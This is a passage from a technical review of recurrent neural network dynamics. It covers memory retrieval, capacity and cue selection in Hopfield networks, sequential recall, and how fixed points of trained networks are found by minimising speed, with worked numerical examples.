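That changes if the patterns have different gains. Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024), in *Input-driven dynamics for robust memory retrieval in Hopfield networks*, study this case in a model whose input sets the gains. They prove that a memory exists if its own gain is above 1, but that when several memories exist, each one's gain must exceed a second, higher threshold for it to be stable. For tanh units, if pattern 2 has gain 2, the eigenvalue at memory 1 in the direction of pattern 2 is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²κ₁). This is negative only if κ₁ is above 0.88, which requires pattern 1 to have a gain above about 1.25.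 If its gain is between 1 and 1.25, memory 1 is a saddle, and any small component of pattern 2 grows until it replaces pattern 1.

### Noisy binary units

Binary units lead to almost the same equation if their updates are random. Let a unit with input z take the value +1 with probability ½(1 + tanh βz), where a large β means little noise. Set g = 1 and suppose that the state overlaps only with pattern 1. Unit i then receives the input ξ₁ᵢm, and its expected next value is tanh(βξ₁ᵢm) = ξ₁ᵢ tanh(βm). If all units update together, averaging over them gives

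m(t+1) = tanh(βm(t))

with random deviations of order 1/√N. At β = 2, an initial overlap of 0.2 grows to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.86 in three steps and settles at 0.96. That is the same value as before because at a fixed point κ = βm satisfies κ = β tanh κ, so β takes over the role of g. Here, though, 0.96 does mean errors. About 2% of the units are wrong at any moment, and which ones they are keeps changing.

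Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives the version for units that update one at a time, dm/dt = −m + tanh(βm), by following the probability distribution of m. Each flip changes m by only 2/N, so in a very large network the distribution does not spread and m moves deterministically. This result holds over any fixed length of time. In a finite network, fluctuations start to matter after a time that grows without limit as N does.

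The equation involves only m because the units' inputs depend on the state only through m. The weights don't need to be symmetric. Coolen also derives one equation for one number when the weights are Jᵢⱼ = ηᵢξⱼ/N, where the list η that the network writes into its state differs from the list ξ that it reads out. A similar reduction is therefore possible for trained networks, whose weights are rarely symmetric.

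### Several patterns at once

If the state contains several patterns, there is one equation for each:

dκₚ/dt = −κₚ + g mₚ

The equations are coupled, because each overlap mₚ depends on all the κ's through tanh. With two patterns, half of the units have the same value in both and the other half have opposite values, so

m₁ = ½[tanh(κ₁ + κ₂) + tanh(κ₁ − κ₂)]
m₂ = ½[tanh(κ₁ + κ₂) − tanh(κ₁ − κ₂)]

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives separate equations for the sum κ₁ + κ₂ and the difference κ₁ − κ₂, and each has the same form as the one-pattern equation. In these variables, a network with two stored patterns is therefore the same system as the pair of unconnected units from the earlier example, with the same nine fixed points. At g = 2, the four attractors have a sum and a difference each equal to ±1.915, which gives (κ₁, κ₂) = (1.915, 0), (0, 1.915) and their negatives.

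The saddles include the equal mixture κ₁ = κ₂ = 0.96, which lies on the separatrix between the two memories. A state that starts with κ₁ > κ₂ > 0 always ends at pattern 1, however small the initial difference between κ₁ and κ₂.

Three random patterns can form a mixture that is stable. Set κ₁ = κ₂ = κ₃ = κ and consider the units where pattern 1 is +1. In a large network, the other two patterns are both +1 at a quarter of them, so these units have activity 3κ. At half of them the other two disagree, which leaves κ. At the last quarter both are −1, which leaves −κ. The overlap with pattern 1 is

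m = ¼ tanh 3κ + ½ tanh κ − ¼ tanh κ = ¼(tanh 3κ + tanh κ)

and by symmetry the other two overlaps are equal to it. At very high gain both hyperbolic tangents approach 1 and m approaches ½, the value for noiseless binary units.

The mixture is a fixed point where κ = gm, which has a solution for every g above 1, but it is not always stable. The least stable disturbance strengthens one pattern and weakens another. Its eigenvalue is −1 + g(1 − tanh²κ), where κ is the value at the mixture. At g = 2, κ is 0.835 and the eigenvalue is +0.07, so the mixture is a saddle, although the stored patterns are firmly stable. At g = 3, the eigenvalue is −0.37 and the mixture is an attractor. The sign changes at g ≈ 2.17. For noisy units, this corresponds to a noise level 1/β of 0.46, which agrees with the critical value in *Spin-glass models of neural networks*. A gain between 1 and 2.17 therefore keeps the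 memories without these spurious attractors, but outputs are weaker and retrieval is slower.

*Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) treats the noiseless binary case rigorously. When an odd number n of patterns contribute equally, the mixture's overlap with each is 2^(1−n) times the binomial coefficient "n − 1 choose (n − 1)/2". This gives 1/2 for three patterns, 3/8 for five and 5/16 for seven. Patterns can also contribute unequally. One such mixture combines five patterns, with overlaps of 1/2 with two of them and 1/4 with the other three. Each unit takes the value shared by the first two patterns, or the majority value of the other three if the first two disagree.

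Gayrard proves that a given mixture remains a fixed point as long as the number of stored patterns, P, is at most a constant times N/ln N. The limit for exact recall of the patterns grows at the same rate. The number of mixtures of n patterns grows like Pⁿ, so mixtures far outnumber the memories. She conjectures that her list contains every local minimum that overlaps noticeably with a finite number of patterns, but this remains unproven.

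### Crosstalk as noise

The derivation so far assumes that overlaps with the other patterns are negligible. Two random patterns typically overlap by about 1/√N, so the combined effect of these overlaps vanishes in a large network if P is fixed. By Coolen's condition, a set of overlaps evolves deterministically when their number is small compared with √N, which means well below 100 for 10,000 units. If the load α = P/N stays constant as N grows, the many small overlaps add up to an effect as large as the signal.

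Amit and colleagues treat their sum as Gaussian noise. Consider noiseless binary units near pattern 1, and multiply each unit's input by its correct value. The result is the overlap m plus crosstalk with variance αr. If the state were unrelated to the other patterns, r would be 1. A unit is correct if this total is positive, so the overlap, which is the fraction of correct units minus the fraction of wrong ones, is

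m = erf(m/√(2αr))

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

The size of the noise, r, also depends on the state. A small accidental overlap with another pattern pushes some undecided units towards that pattern, which increases the overlap, which pushes more units. If each round adds a fraction C of the previous increase, the total is 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C) times the original overlap. Its variance grows by the square of this factor:

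r = 1/(1 − C)², with C = √(2/(παr)) exp(−m²/(2αr))

C is proportional to the density of units whose input is close to zero, because a small change in input can flip those units. Amit and colleagues derived these equations with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The equations have to be solved together because m and the noise depend on each other.

They can still be condensed into one. With y = m/√(2αr), the ratio of signal to noise apart from a factor of √2, they become

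√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²)

As y increases from 0, the right-hand side rises to a maximum at y ≈ 1.51 and then falls, so every load α below the value at this maximum has two solutions. At α = 0.1 their overlaps are about 0.998 and 0.86, and only the larger one is stable. As the load increases, the two solutions move closer until they meet at α = 0.138, with an overlap of 0.967, and disappear. Just below this capacity, the network recalls its patterns with fewer than 2% of units wrong. Just above it, no retrieval state is left. The memory is lost suddenly, unlike in the pitchfork, where it shrinks to nothing as g approaches 1.

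The feedback causes most of the loss in capacity, even though at capacity it makes the crosstalk's standard deviation only 22% larger than for unrelated patterns. If r were fixed at 1, the retrieval solution would weaken gradually as α increased and disappear only at α = 2/π, or about 0.64.

Three-pattern mixtures are even more fragile. Amit and colleagues find that they exist only below a load of about 0.03, so between 0.03 and 0.138 the network keeps its memories but has no three-pattern mixtures. Load and random noise have similar effects here because both eliminate the shallow attractors first.

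The calculation assumes a symmetry between copies of the system ("replica symmetry") that fails when there is no noise. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) argue that the failure hardly affects the retrieval states, and their simulations support this.

### Why the path needs more than one equation

These equations locate the final state, and they also work for the first step towards it. Suppose a noiseless binary network starts in a random state that has overlap m₀ with pattern 1, and all units update at once. The state is not yet correlated with the other patterns, so r = 1 and the new overlap is erf(m₀/√(2α)). At α = 0.2, well above capacity, an overlap of 0.5 grows to 0.74.

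No retrieval state exists at this load, yet repeating the formula gives an overlap that reaches 0.97 and stays there. The error arises because crosstalk from the other patterns changes the state at the first step, and the same patterns then disturb it again, so the noise at one step is correlated with the noise at earlier steps. Two states with the same overlap can therefore evolve differently if one is a freshly corrupted pattern and the other has been drifting for a while.

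Coolen explains that closed equations at such loads need functions of two times. A correlation function measures how similar the activity is at two times, and a response function measures how much a small input at one time changes the activity later. Clark (2025) derives such equations for graded units in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*. The equations describe a single representative unit, which receives the signal from the retrieved pattern, Gaussian noise that is correlated over time, and delayed feedback from its own past output, which reaches it through the other units.

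Clark solves them by guessing the two functions, simulating many copies of the representative unit, recomputing the functions from the copies, and repeating until the functions stop changing. The computation grows with the square of the simulated time, which limits how long a period he can simulate. The theory agrees closely with direct simulations of 20,000 units over the times he could reach.

### Recall after the fixed points have gone

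Clark's tanh networks lose their retrieval fixed points at a load of about 0.13, where his gain setting corresponds to g ≈ 4.2. Above this load, no starting overlap leads to stable retrieval. The network's overlap with the pattern still rises quickly at first, often to a high value, and then declines much more slowly. Clark normalizes the overlap by the overall size of the activity so that weaker outputs do not look like a worse match.

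The energy also drops quickly at first and then declines slowly for a long time. Clark concludes that the energy landscape near a stored pattern remains almost flat after the minimum has disappeared, and the state lingers there before it drifts away. When he plots the highest overlap reached against the starting overlap, the curves change smoothly as the load passes capacity. The sudden collapse in the theory of Amit and colleagues applies only to the final state. Below capacity, a cue outside the basin of attraction can also bring the network close to the memory for a while.

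Clark traces this observation to 1987, when Gardner, Derrida and Mottishaw showed that the overlap of binary networks can grow during the first few steps for loads up to 2/π. A later group led by Horner also saw the effect but called it "not very efficient". How useful it is depends on the readout. A memory stored at a fixed point can be read at any late time, while a passing one is best read at a particular moment. Above capacity, this moment comes latest for intermediate starting overlaps, roughly where the edge of the basin used to be. Something outside the network has to read the passing memory at about the right time or hold it in place. Clark cites work by Del Gaudio and colleagues in which fast changes to the connections during recall turn the slow region into a real minimum.

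A change to the network can affect stable and passing recall in opposite ways. In *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation*, Nicoletti, D'Amico and Negri (2025) replace each binary unit with a d-dimensional vector of fixed length. The load at which stable retrieval ends shrinks in proportion to 1/d, while the load up to which the first step improves the overlap grows in proportion to d. They do not know why. Clark suggests that a larger d widens the slow regions, so they would interfere with each other at lower loads but also survive to higher ones.

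These results are for random patterns and noiseless dynamics, and whether brains retrieve memories this way is an open question. Clark proposes checking neural recordings from memory tasks for activity whose similarity to the stored pattern rises fast and fades slowly. He would find this evidence most convincing on trials where the animal answers incorrectly.

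## How a cue selects the memory that is retrieved

A network with several stable memories needs a cue to select one of them. In models of associative memory, the cue can set the network's starting state, provide a constant input, provide a brief pulse of input, or change the connections so that the network is more likely to retrieve some memories than others.

### The cue as a starting state

In Hopfield's original scheme, the cue is the network's starting state. To test how damaged a cue can be, Hopfield stored 5 random patterns in 30 units, changed some bits of a memory at random and let the network run. With up to 5 wrong bits, the network reached the nearest memory in more than 90% of trials. With more errors, the success rate fell smoothly, to 20% at 12 wrong bits.

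A cue with 5 wrong bits out of 30 has an overlap of 0.67 with the stored pattern, and a cue with 12 wrong bits has an overlap of 0.2. Even the 20% success rate is twice the chance level, because the five patterns and their reverses make ten possible targets. The decline is gradual partly because the units update in random order, so the same ambiguous state can lead to different memories.

Mapping the basins exactly is impractical for all but the smallest networks, since even 30 binary units have about a billion starting states. In *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks*, Arai, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) instead followed only 200 starting states in networks of 20 units. Their units update simultaneously and flip only if the opposing input reaches a threshold. Without a threshold, only 7.5% of 100,000 networks were free of cycles. The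 share rose to 67% with a threshold of 2.5 and to 100% with a threshold of 4.5, but the highest threshold also produced many spurious fixed points.

A cue can also be incomplete rather than wrong. For this case, Hopfield suggested that a hardware memory hold the known bits fixed while the others adjust, so that crosstalk cannot overwrite the known bits. The cue then influences retrieval throughout, instead of only setting the starting state.

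The larger difficulty is that a brain circuit is already in some state when a cue arrives. Betteti and colleagues point out that the literature does not explain how an external input becomes a starting state. To explain this, we have to include the input in the network's equations.

### A constant input

Take the network with gain g = 2 and give every unit an input in the direction of pattern 1, so that the whole input is hξ₁. The reduction to one equation works as before, with one extra term:

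dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ + h

Suppose the network is in the attractor at κ = −1.915, the reverse of pattern 1, and the cue favours pattern 1. Solving for the fixed points at increasing values of h gives:

| Input h | Opposite memory | Separatrix | Cued memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.915 | 0 | 1.915 |
| 0.25 | −1.59 | −0.26 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | −1.10 | −0.67 | 2.47 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 2.58 |

The opposite memory and the separatrix approach each other, meet and disappear in a *saddle-node bifurcation*, the continuous-time version of the fold. They meet where the slope of the right-hand side is zero, so −1 + 2(1 − tanh²κ) = 0, which gives tanh κ = −1/√2 and κ = −0.881. The velocity there is 0.881 − 1.414 + h, which is positive if h exceeds 0.533. Above that value, the state moves upwards from every negative κ until it reaches the cued memory.

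A cue has a lasting effect only if it exceeds the threshold. An input of 0.5 moves the state from −1.915 to −1.10, but the state returns when the input ends. An input of 0.6, if it lasts long enough, moves the state to the positive side, where it stays after the input ends. Switching it back requires an input below −0.533.

The same threshold applies to switching between two memories. With two orthogonal patterns stored at g = 2, the sum κ₁ + κ₂ and the difference κ₁ − κ₂ each follow the one-variable equation. An input hξ₁ adds h to both equations. If the network starts in pattern 2, the sum starts at +1.915 and stays positive. The difference starts at −1.915 and must become positive for the network to switch to pattern 1, which happens only if h exceeds 0.533.

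If the input also contains pattern 2, with strength h₂, the force on the difference is h₁ − h₂. A cue with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.8 therefore exerts a force of only 0.2, and the network stays in pattern 2 even though the cue resembles pattern 1 more.

In some models, the input creates the memory state. *Dynamic Organization of Hierarchical Memories* trains a network on pairs of inputs and targets. Applying a learned input at the strength used in training produces an attractor that matches the target, with an overlap close to 1. Removing the input would show whether the network can also hold this state on its own.

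### A brief pulse

A pulse only has to carry the state across the separatrix, because the network's own dynamics complete the switch. The minimum duration is the time the state takes to get from −1.915 to 0 while the input is on. Since time equals distance divided by velocity, this is

T = ∫ dκ / (−κ + 2 tanh κ + h), from −1.915 to 0

For h = 1, numerical integration gives T ≈ 3.08, in units of the leak's time constant. A pulse that lasts 3.0 brings the state to about −0.08, and the state returns to −1.915 after the pulse ends. A pulse that lasts 3.2 brings the state just past 0, and it then climbs to +1.915 without further input.

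The required duration depends strongly on the strength of the pulse:

| Pulse strength h | Shortest pulse that switches the memory |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none is long enough |
| 0.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 |

At h = 0.6 the opposite memory no longer exists, but the velocity near κ = −0.88 is only 0.067, so the state spends most of the pulse crossing that region.

If a pulse is very strong and very short, the leak and the connections have a negligible effect while it lasts, and the pulse shifts κ by h times its duration. This suggests how an input could set the network's starting state. But the shift adds to the current value of κ, so the pulse must also be strong enough to outweigh the previous memory.

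Pulses can also select a memory in more realistic models. *Associative memory model with long-tail-distributed Hebbian synaptic connections* simulates a network whose neurons all fire at low rates at first. Briefly stimulating the neurons that belong to one pattern moves the network into a retrieval state, in which those neurons fire much faster than the rest. This works if the number of stored patterns is within a certain range. Engineers also use pulses to train networks on memory tasks, as in the three-bit example below.

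### Cues that mix several memories

Hopfield saw the ability to choose one memory as a main advantage of his network over earlier linear memories. If a linear memory has learned to produce output 1 for one stimulus and output 2 for another, a mixture of 60% of the first stimulus and 40% of the second produces a meaningless 60/40 blend of the outputs. A nonlinear network will usually settle on output 1. But this argument applies when the cue sets the network's starting state, and a constant input can prevent the network from choosing.

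Three orthogonal patterns are enough to show this. Suppose the gain is 2 and the cue contains pattern 1 with strength 2 and patterns 2 and 3 with strength 1.5 each. At a quarter of the units, patterns 2 and 3 both have the opposite sign to pattern 1, so the external input in the direction of pattern 1 is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. Even when the network is in pattern 1, the connections cannot keep these units at their pattern 1 values against this input.

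Solving the equations gives a single fixed point. Its outputs overlap with the three patterns by 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, so it is almost exactly the three-way mixture. The network reaches this fixed point from every starting state, including pattern 1. The input has tilted the energy landscape so far that its only minimum is no longer near a memory.

If this cue stops, the network's state is still slightly closer to pattern 1 than to the other two. At this gain the equal mixture is a saddle, so the difference grows until the network settles in pattern 1. This happens slowly because the saddle repels only weakly. A mixed cue can therefore retrieve a single pattern when given as a pulse, even if it fails to do so as a constant input.

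Simulations by Betteti and colleagues support this. Their cues contained one dominant memory with a strength between 2 and 3.5, and all the others with strengths between 0.8 and 1.5. With a constant cue, the classic network settled in a mixed state. When they switched the cue off after a short time, the network recalled the dominant memory. They still object to using short cues, because each new pulse drives the whole network at once and erases what it was doing before.

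### Letting the cue change the weights

Their alternative, the *input-driven plasticity* model, does not add the cue u to the units' inputs at all. The cue changes the connections instead:

J(u) = (1/N) Σₚ gₚξₚξₚᵀ, where gₚ = ξₚ·u/N

The number gₚ measures how much of pattern p the cue contains, and it becomes the gain of that memory. Betteti and colleagues call gₚ a saliency weight and don't divide it by N. The division is needed to make gₚ equal the strength of pattern p in the cue. A cue that contains only pattern 1 gives every other memory a gain of 0. The classic network corresponds to a cue that contains all the patterns equally.

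As in the earlier example with unequal gains, a memory exists only if its gain is above 1, and it is a saddle unless its gain also exceeds a second threshold. That threshold rises with the largest gain in the network, g_max. For orthogonal patterns and tanh units it is arccosh(√g_max)/√(1 − 1/g_max), which gives:

| Largest gain | Gain another memory needs to be stable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.40 |
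| 5 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.92 |

Betteti and colleagues prove that if the strongest memory has a gain above 1, it always exceeds the second threshold, so at least one memory is stable. If all gains are below 1, the network has no memories and settles at the origin, where all activities are zero. They call this the confusion state and regard it as plausible, since an unclear stimulus often reminds us of nothing.

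The gains also change the depth of the memories' energy wells. The energy per unit at the memory is about 0.33 lower than at the origin when the gain is 2, but only 0.12 lower when the gain is 1.5. Noise can therefore push the network out of the weaker memory more easily than out of the stronger one.

The cue that forced the classic network into a mixture gives gains of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. All three exceed the second threshold of 1.25, so all three memories remain stable, and a network that starts in pattern 2 stays there instead of moving to pattern 1. With gains of 2, 1.2 and 1.2, memories 2 and 3 fall below the threshold and become saddles, so the network leaves them.

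Changing the gains also cannot select between a pattern and its reverse. Each pattern enters the connections as the product ξₚξₚᵀ, and reversing all the pattern's signs does not change this product. Even when only one memory exists, the starting state determines whether the network retrieves the pattern or its reverse.

### The comparison with the classic network

Betteti and colleagues changed the dominant memory in the cue several times during each simulation and averaged the overlaps over 50 starting states. Without noise, if each change made the previous memory unstable, the network stayed near that memory for some time, then retrieved the new dominant memory while the cue was still on. If the previous memory remained stable, the network retrieved the first memory correctly but never switched to another.

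They then added noise with standard deviation parameter σ = 8. By itself, this noise would make each unit's activity fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 5.7, while the activity at a memory is at most 3.5. Retrieval is still possible because the noise is independent across units, so it mostly cancels in the overlap.

The classic network with a pulsed cue followed the cue while it lasted, but afterwards the noise prevented it from reaching any memory. The input-driven network retrieved the dominant memory, and the noise helped it leave memories that were no longer dominant. It held the previous memory for about one time constant after each change. Betteti and colleagues think this delay could protect it against brief errors in the input.

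This comparison favours the new model in two ways. The input-driven network keeps receiving the cue during the noisy period, while the pulsed network has to manage without it. Also, the equations give every memory in the classic network a gain of 1, compared with 2 to 3.5 for the dominant memory in the new one, and stronger connections make any memory more resistant to noise. A classic network with the same gain would show how much of the benefit comes from selecting among memories. (The simulations use steeper units than the theory, which lowers the existence threshold from 1 to 0.2.)

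The model also makes the strong assumption that synapses change with the cue during a single retrieval and then return to their previous strength. Biological synapses do have short-term plasticity, and Betteti and colleagues build on earlier models that use it. But the change required at one synapse depends on how well the cue matches each pattern across the entire network, while a synapse receives signals only from the two neurons it connects.

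A second version of the model avoids this difficulty by adding a layer with one unit per memory. These units compute the overlaps, a separate layer multiplies each overlap by its gain, and the result goes back to the main network through fixed connections. This version still needs a way to compute the gains from the cue, and Betteti and colleagues leave open how that would work if the cue came from a different brain region with its own code. Their energy argument also requires the cue to change slowly compared with the network.

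### From one memory to the next

An external cue can make one memory unstable and strengthen another, and activity inside the network could do the same. *Emerging phenomena in neural networks with dynamic synapses and their computational implications* reviews one such mechanism, synaptic depression, in which synapses weaken with use. This destabilizes the attractor the network is in, so the network switches rapidly between memories.

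Betteti, Baggio and Zampieri (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of Sequential Retrieval in Input-Driven Hopfield Networks*, use slow feedback to make the network visit its memories in a chosen order. Each memory has a slow variable zₚ, and its gain is zₚ². In units of the slow time constant,

dzₚ/dt = −zₚ + k mₚ₋₁

where mₚ₋₁ is the overlap with the preceding memory in the sequence and k is the strength of the feedback. While the network is in memory 1, z₁ decays and z₂ grows.

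They solve the model for units whose output equals their activity between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. At a memory with a gain above 1, all units are in the flat part of this curve, so the memory is stable whatever the other gains are. Suppose z₁ starts at a value Z above 1, with z₂ at 0. Then z₁ = Ze⁻ᵗ, and the memory lasts until z₁ reaches 1, at time t = ln Z. By then z₂ has grown to k(1 − e⁻ᵗ), so the starting value for the second memory is

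Z(new) = k(1 − 1/Z)

The whole sequence can therefore be computed by repeatedly applying a formula to one number, Z. With k = 3 and a start at Z = 3, the values are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. The fourth value is not above 1, so the fourth memory never forms and the activity dies out. With k = 5, the same start gives 3, 3.33, 3.5 and 3.57, and the values approach 3.62. The sequence then continues indefinitely, and each memory lasts ln 3.62 ≈ 1.29 slow time constants.

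A sequence can sustain itself only if Z = k(1 − 1/Z) has a solution, which requires the feedback strength k to be at least 4. The first value of Z must also be large enough. With k = 5, a sequence that starts below Z = 1.38 dies out.

*Memory flows* (Betteti, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to smoothly saturating units. With these units, a memory becomes a saddle when its successor's gain is high enough, while its own gain is still above 1. For the response function x/(1 + |x|) and gains equal to |zₚ|, the critical feedback strength is about 12.74 instead of 4, so the value of 4 is specific to one version of the model. In simulations with tanh units and random patterns, activity died out at k = 3 and continued at k = 5.

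The predictions closely match simulations of 256 units with 15 orthogonal patterns, five of which form a cycle. At k = 15, the predicted peak of the slow variables is 6.78, and the simulated peak was about 6.95. The network switches slightly later than the theory's escape time, because it needs time to move away from the saddle. Noise shortens this delay, and strong noise makes the network switch too early.

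Similar patterns are harder to recall in order. Reliability fell sharply when the average overlap between patterns exceeded about 0.16, and no correct transitions occurred above 0.25. With random patterns, crosstalk sustained small transitions even at a feedback strength where the theory predicts collapse.

Researchers have known since 1986 that asymmetric connections from each pattern to the next can produce sequences. Both papers compare their model with a version of this idea that has no slow variable, and find that this version passes through mixtures of memories at irregular intervals. But the original proposals included a delay that gave the network time to settle in each memory, so the comparison does not show that the new model is better than the originals.

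*Memory flows* also leaves open whether its network can always move away from a memory without noise. If the state is exactly a multiple of pattern 1, it has no component of pattern 2 for the instability to amplify, so the network can stay at the saddle until noise or a rounding error moves it off.

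## Finding the fixed points of a trained network

The fixed points of a trained network, unlike those of a Hopfield network, are not known in advance, so the analyst has to search for them in a state space that may have hundreds of dimensions.

### Why running the network forward misses saddles

The simplest search is to start the network in many states and wait for it to stop. This finds stable fixed points but almost never a saddle. For example, the pair of unconnected units with self-connection 2 has a saddle at (1.915, 0). If the network starts at (1.915, 0.000001), it is a millionth away from the separatrix, but this distance grows tenfold every 2.3 units of time. After a time of about 14, the state is far from the saddle and moving toward the attractor at (1.915, 1.915).

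Running the equation backwards in time reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. Points that repel in every direction become attractors, so a backward run can find them. A saddle swaps its attracting and repelling directions but remains a saddle, so running backwards doesn't make it easier to find. Sussillo and Barak therefore searched for fixed points by minimisation instead of following the dynamics.

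### Minimising the speed

Hold the input constant and let F(x) be the velocity at state x. For the standard continuous-time network, F(x) = −x + Jφ(x) + Bu. Now define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This is half the squared speed, or the kinetic energy of a particle with unit mass. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else.

Attractors and saddles are both minima of q. At a small displacement ε from a fixed point, the velocity is about Mε, where M is the Jacobian, so q is about ½|Mε|². For a network with one unit, this is ½λ²ε², which doesn't depend on the sign of the eigenvalue λ. As long as no eigenvalue is zero, q increases in every direction from a fixed point, whether the network's state moves toward the point or away from it.

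The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose an input and hold it constant. For a task with brief input pulses, this is usually zero. If the input stays on during the computation, use its actual value.
2. Run the trained network on its task and pick states at random from its trajectories. These are the starting states for the search.
3. From each starting state, minimise q numerically.
4. Keep the end point if q is below a chosen tolerance.
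5. Merge end points that differ only by numerical error.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point. Its eigenvalues show whether the point is an attractor, a saddle or a repeller, and its eigenvectors show the directions in which the network leaves.
7. Plot the fixed points together with the trajectories on the first two or three principal components, which are the directions in which the network's states vary most.

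The plot is only a projection, so two points that look close together may be far apart along the axes it leaves out.

For step 3, the optimiser needs the gradient of q, which is MᵀF(x). Sussillo and Barak also supply an estimate of q's curvature, MᵀM, which omits the second derivatives of F. If M is invertible, a full step based on this estimate changes the state by −M⁻¹F(x). This is a step of Newton's method for solving F(x) = 0, and it moves the state to where the linear approximation of the velocity is zero.

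For a discrete-time network, F is again one complete update, and the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½|F(h, u) − h|²

For an LSTM, the state h must include both the cell state and the output. Smith and colleagues use the same function without the factor ½ and compute the gradient by automatic differentiation, which works for any differentiable update. The stability test must then be the discrete-time test.

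*FixedPointFinder* (2018), a toolbox by Golub and Sussillo, automates the search for fixed points in networks built in TensorFlow, and now also in PyTorch. It saves a lot of programming, but its results have no stronger guarantee than the method it implements.

### An example with two variables

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with this system:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

It is simple enough to solve by hand. The second velocity is zero only if x₂ = x₁/2. The first is then zero if x₁ is 0, 1 or −1, so the fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian is

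| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of x₁ | −2x₁x₂ | 1 − x₁² |
| Velocity of x₂ | ½ | −1 |

At the origin, the Jacobian's eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0. They are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At the other two fixed points, both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

Now suppose that we don't know this and start from (0.3, −0.2). If we run the system forward, it ends at the attractor (1, ½). If we minimise q with full Newton steps instead, we get:

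| Step | State | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.078 |
| 1 | (0.063, 0.031) | 0.0005 |
| 2 | (−0.0005, −0.0002) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | within 10⁻⁹ of (0, 0) | below 10⁻²⁰ |

The search reaches the saddle in three steps. It does not follow the path the system would take, so we cannot use its end point to determine which basin the starting state belongs to.

### Fixed points that exist only with an input

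Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 tanh units to produce sine waves. A constant input set the frequency to one of 51 values, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. One cycle takes about 63 units of time at the lowest frequency and about 10 at the highest.

Each of the 51 inputs gives a different F, so each needs its own search. Sussillo and Barak held the correct input constant for each oscillation and found a fixed point in the middle of it. None of these points existed without the input, so a search with u = 0 would have missed them.

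At each of these points, 198 directions were stable and two were unstable. The two unstable eigenvalues formed a complex pair, σ ± iω with σ > 0. A state near the fixed point therefore spirals outward, turning through ω radians per unit of time, until the nonlinearity stops the spiral from growing and the state settles into a closed loop. The values of ω closely matched the 51 target frequencies.

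The network never visits these fixed points while it performs the task, and the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not guarantee that a loop far from them keeps the frequency found near them. Sussillo and Barak therefore checked the Taylor expansion along the trajectories. For all 51, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one. The linear approximation still cannot predict the size of the loop, because in a linear system the spiral would grow forever.

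The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop. Sussillo and Barak set these aside because the points inside the loop worked like those of the other 47 oscillations. They could not have chosen between the two points from the search alone.

A network can also switch between rhythms without a lasting input. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained discrete-time networks of 100 units to change rhythm after a brief pulse. In one of these networks, largely the same units produced the two fastest rhythms. Yamaguti and Nakamura set the input to zero, searched near the average activity during each of these rhythms, and found two different unstable fixed points. Both belong to the same dynamical system, and the pulse determines which one the state circles.

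In discrete time, the eigenvalue's angle is the rotation per step. At 1,000 steps per second, the angles correspond to predicted rhythms of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When the network ran freely from the two average states, it produced 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. The predictions are 4% and 7.5% too high, but each falls in the correct frequency band. The unstable eigenvalues had moduli of only 1.008 and 1.011, so a small oscillation at the slower rhythm's fixed point takes about 87 steps to double in amplitude.

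Yamaguti and Nakamura analysed the fixed points of only one of 20 networks in this way. They chose it because a change in the active units could not explain its change of rhythm, so we can't tell from this case how common the mechanism is.

If the input changes in stages, each stage needs its own search. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, analysed a memory task with four periods (context, stimulus, memory and response) and treated each as a separate dynamical system. In their task-trained reference network, the context and memory periods have identical inputs, so they have the same fixed points and differ only in the state in which the network enters them. If the input changes continuously, so does F, and the method does not apply directly. Sussillo and Barak leave this case to future work.

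### Local minima

The minimisation can end at a state where the network slows down but does not stop. In the one-variable network with gain 2 and a constant cue of 0.6, the fixed point for the opposite memory has disappeared, but the velocity has a minimum near κ = −0.88, where q is about 0.0023. Gradient descent on q ends there from any starting value below 0.88 and reaches the one remaining fixed point only from larger values.

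The gradient MᵀF(x) can be zero when the velocity F(x) is not, if the transposed Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue and the velocity points along the corresponding eigenvector. According to Sussillo and Barak, this is the most common kind of local minimum in high-dimensional networks. The final value of q distinguishes such a minimum from a fixed point if the tolerance is strict enough. Some local minima are still useful, because a network whose state changes slowly enough can hold a memory for the length of a task.

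### How small is small enough?

A computer almost never returns exactly zero, so someone has to choose a tolerance, and published choices differ enormously:

- Sussillo and Barak set the optimiser's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the sine-wave network and counted a point as fixed if q was of that order. This corresponds to a speed of about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of ordinary double-precision arithmetic.
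- The Python library canns has a default tolerance of 10⁻¹² for q and stops after at most 5,000 iterations. This corresponds to a speed of about 10⁻⁶.
- Yamaguti and Nakamura accepted points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, or a speed of 10⁻⁵ per step, although their two points reached values below 10⁻¹⁸.

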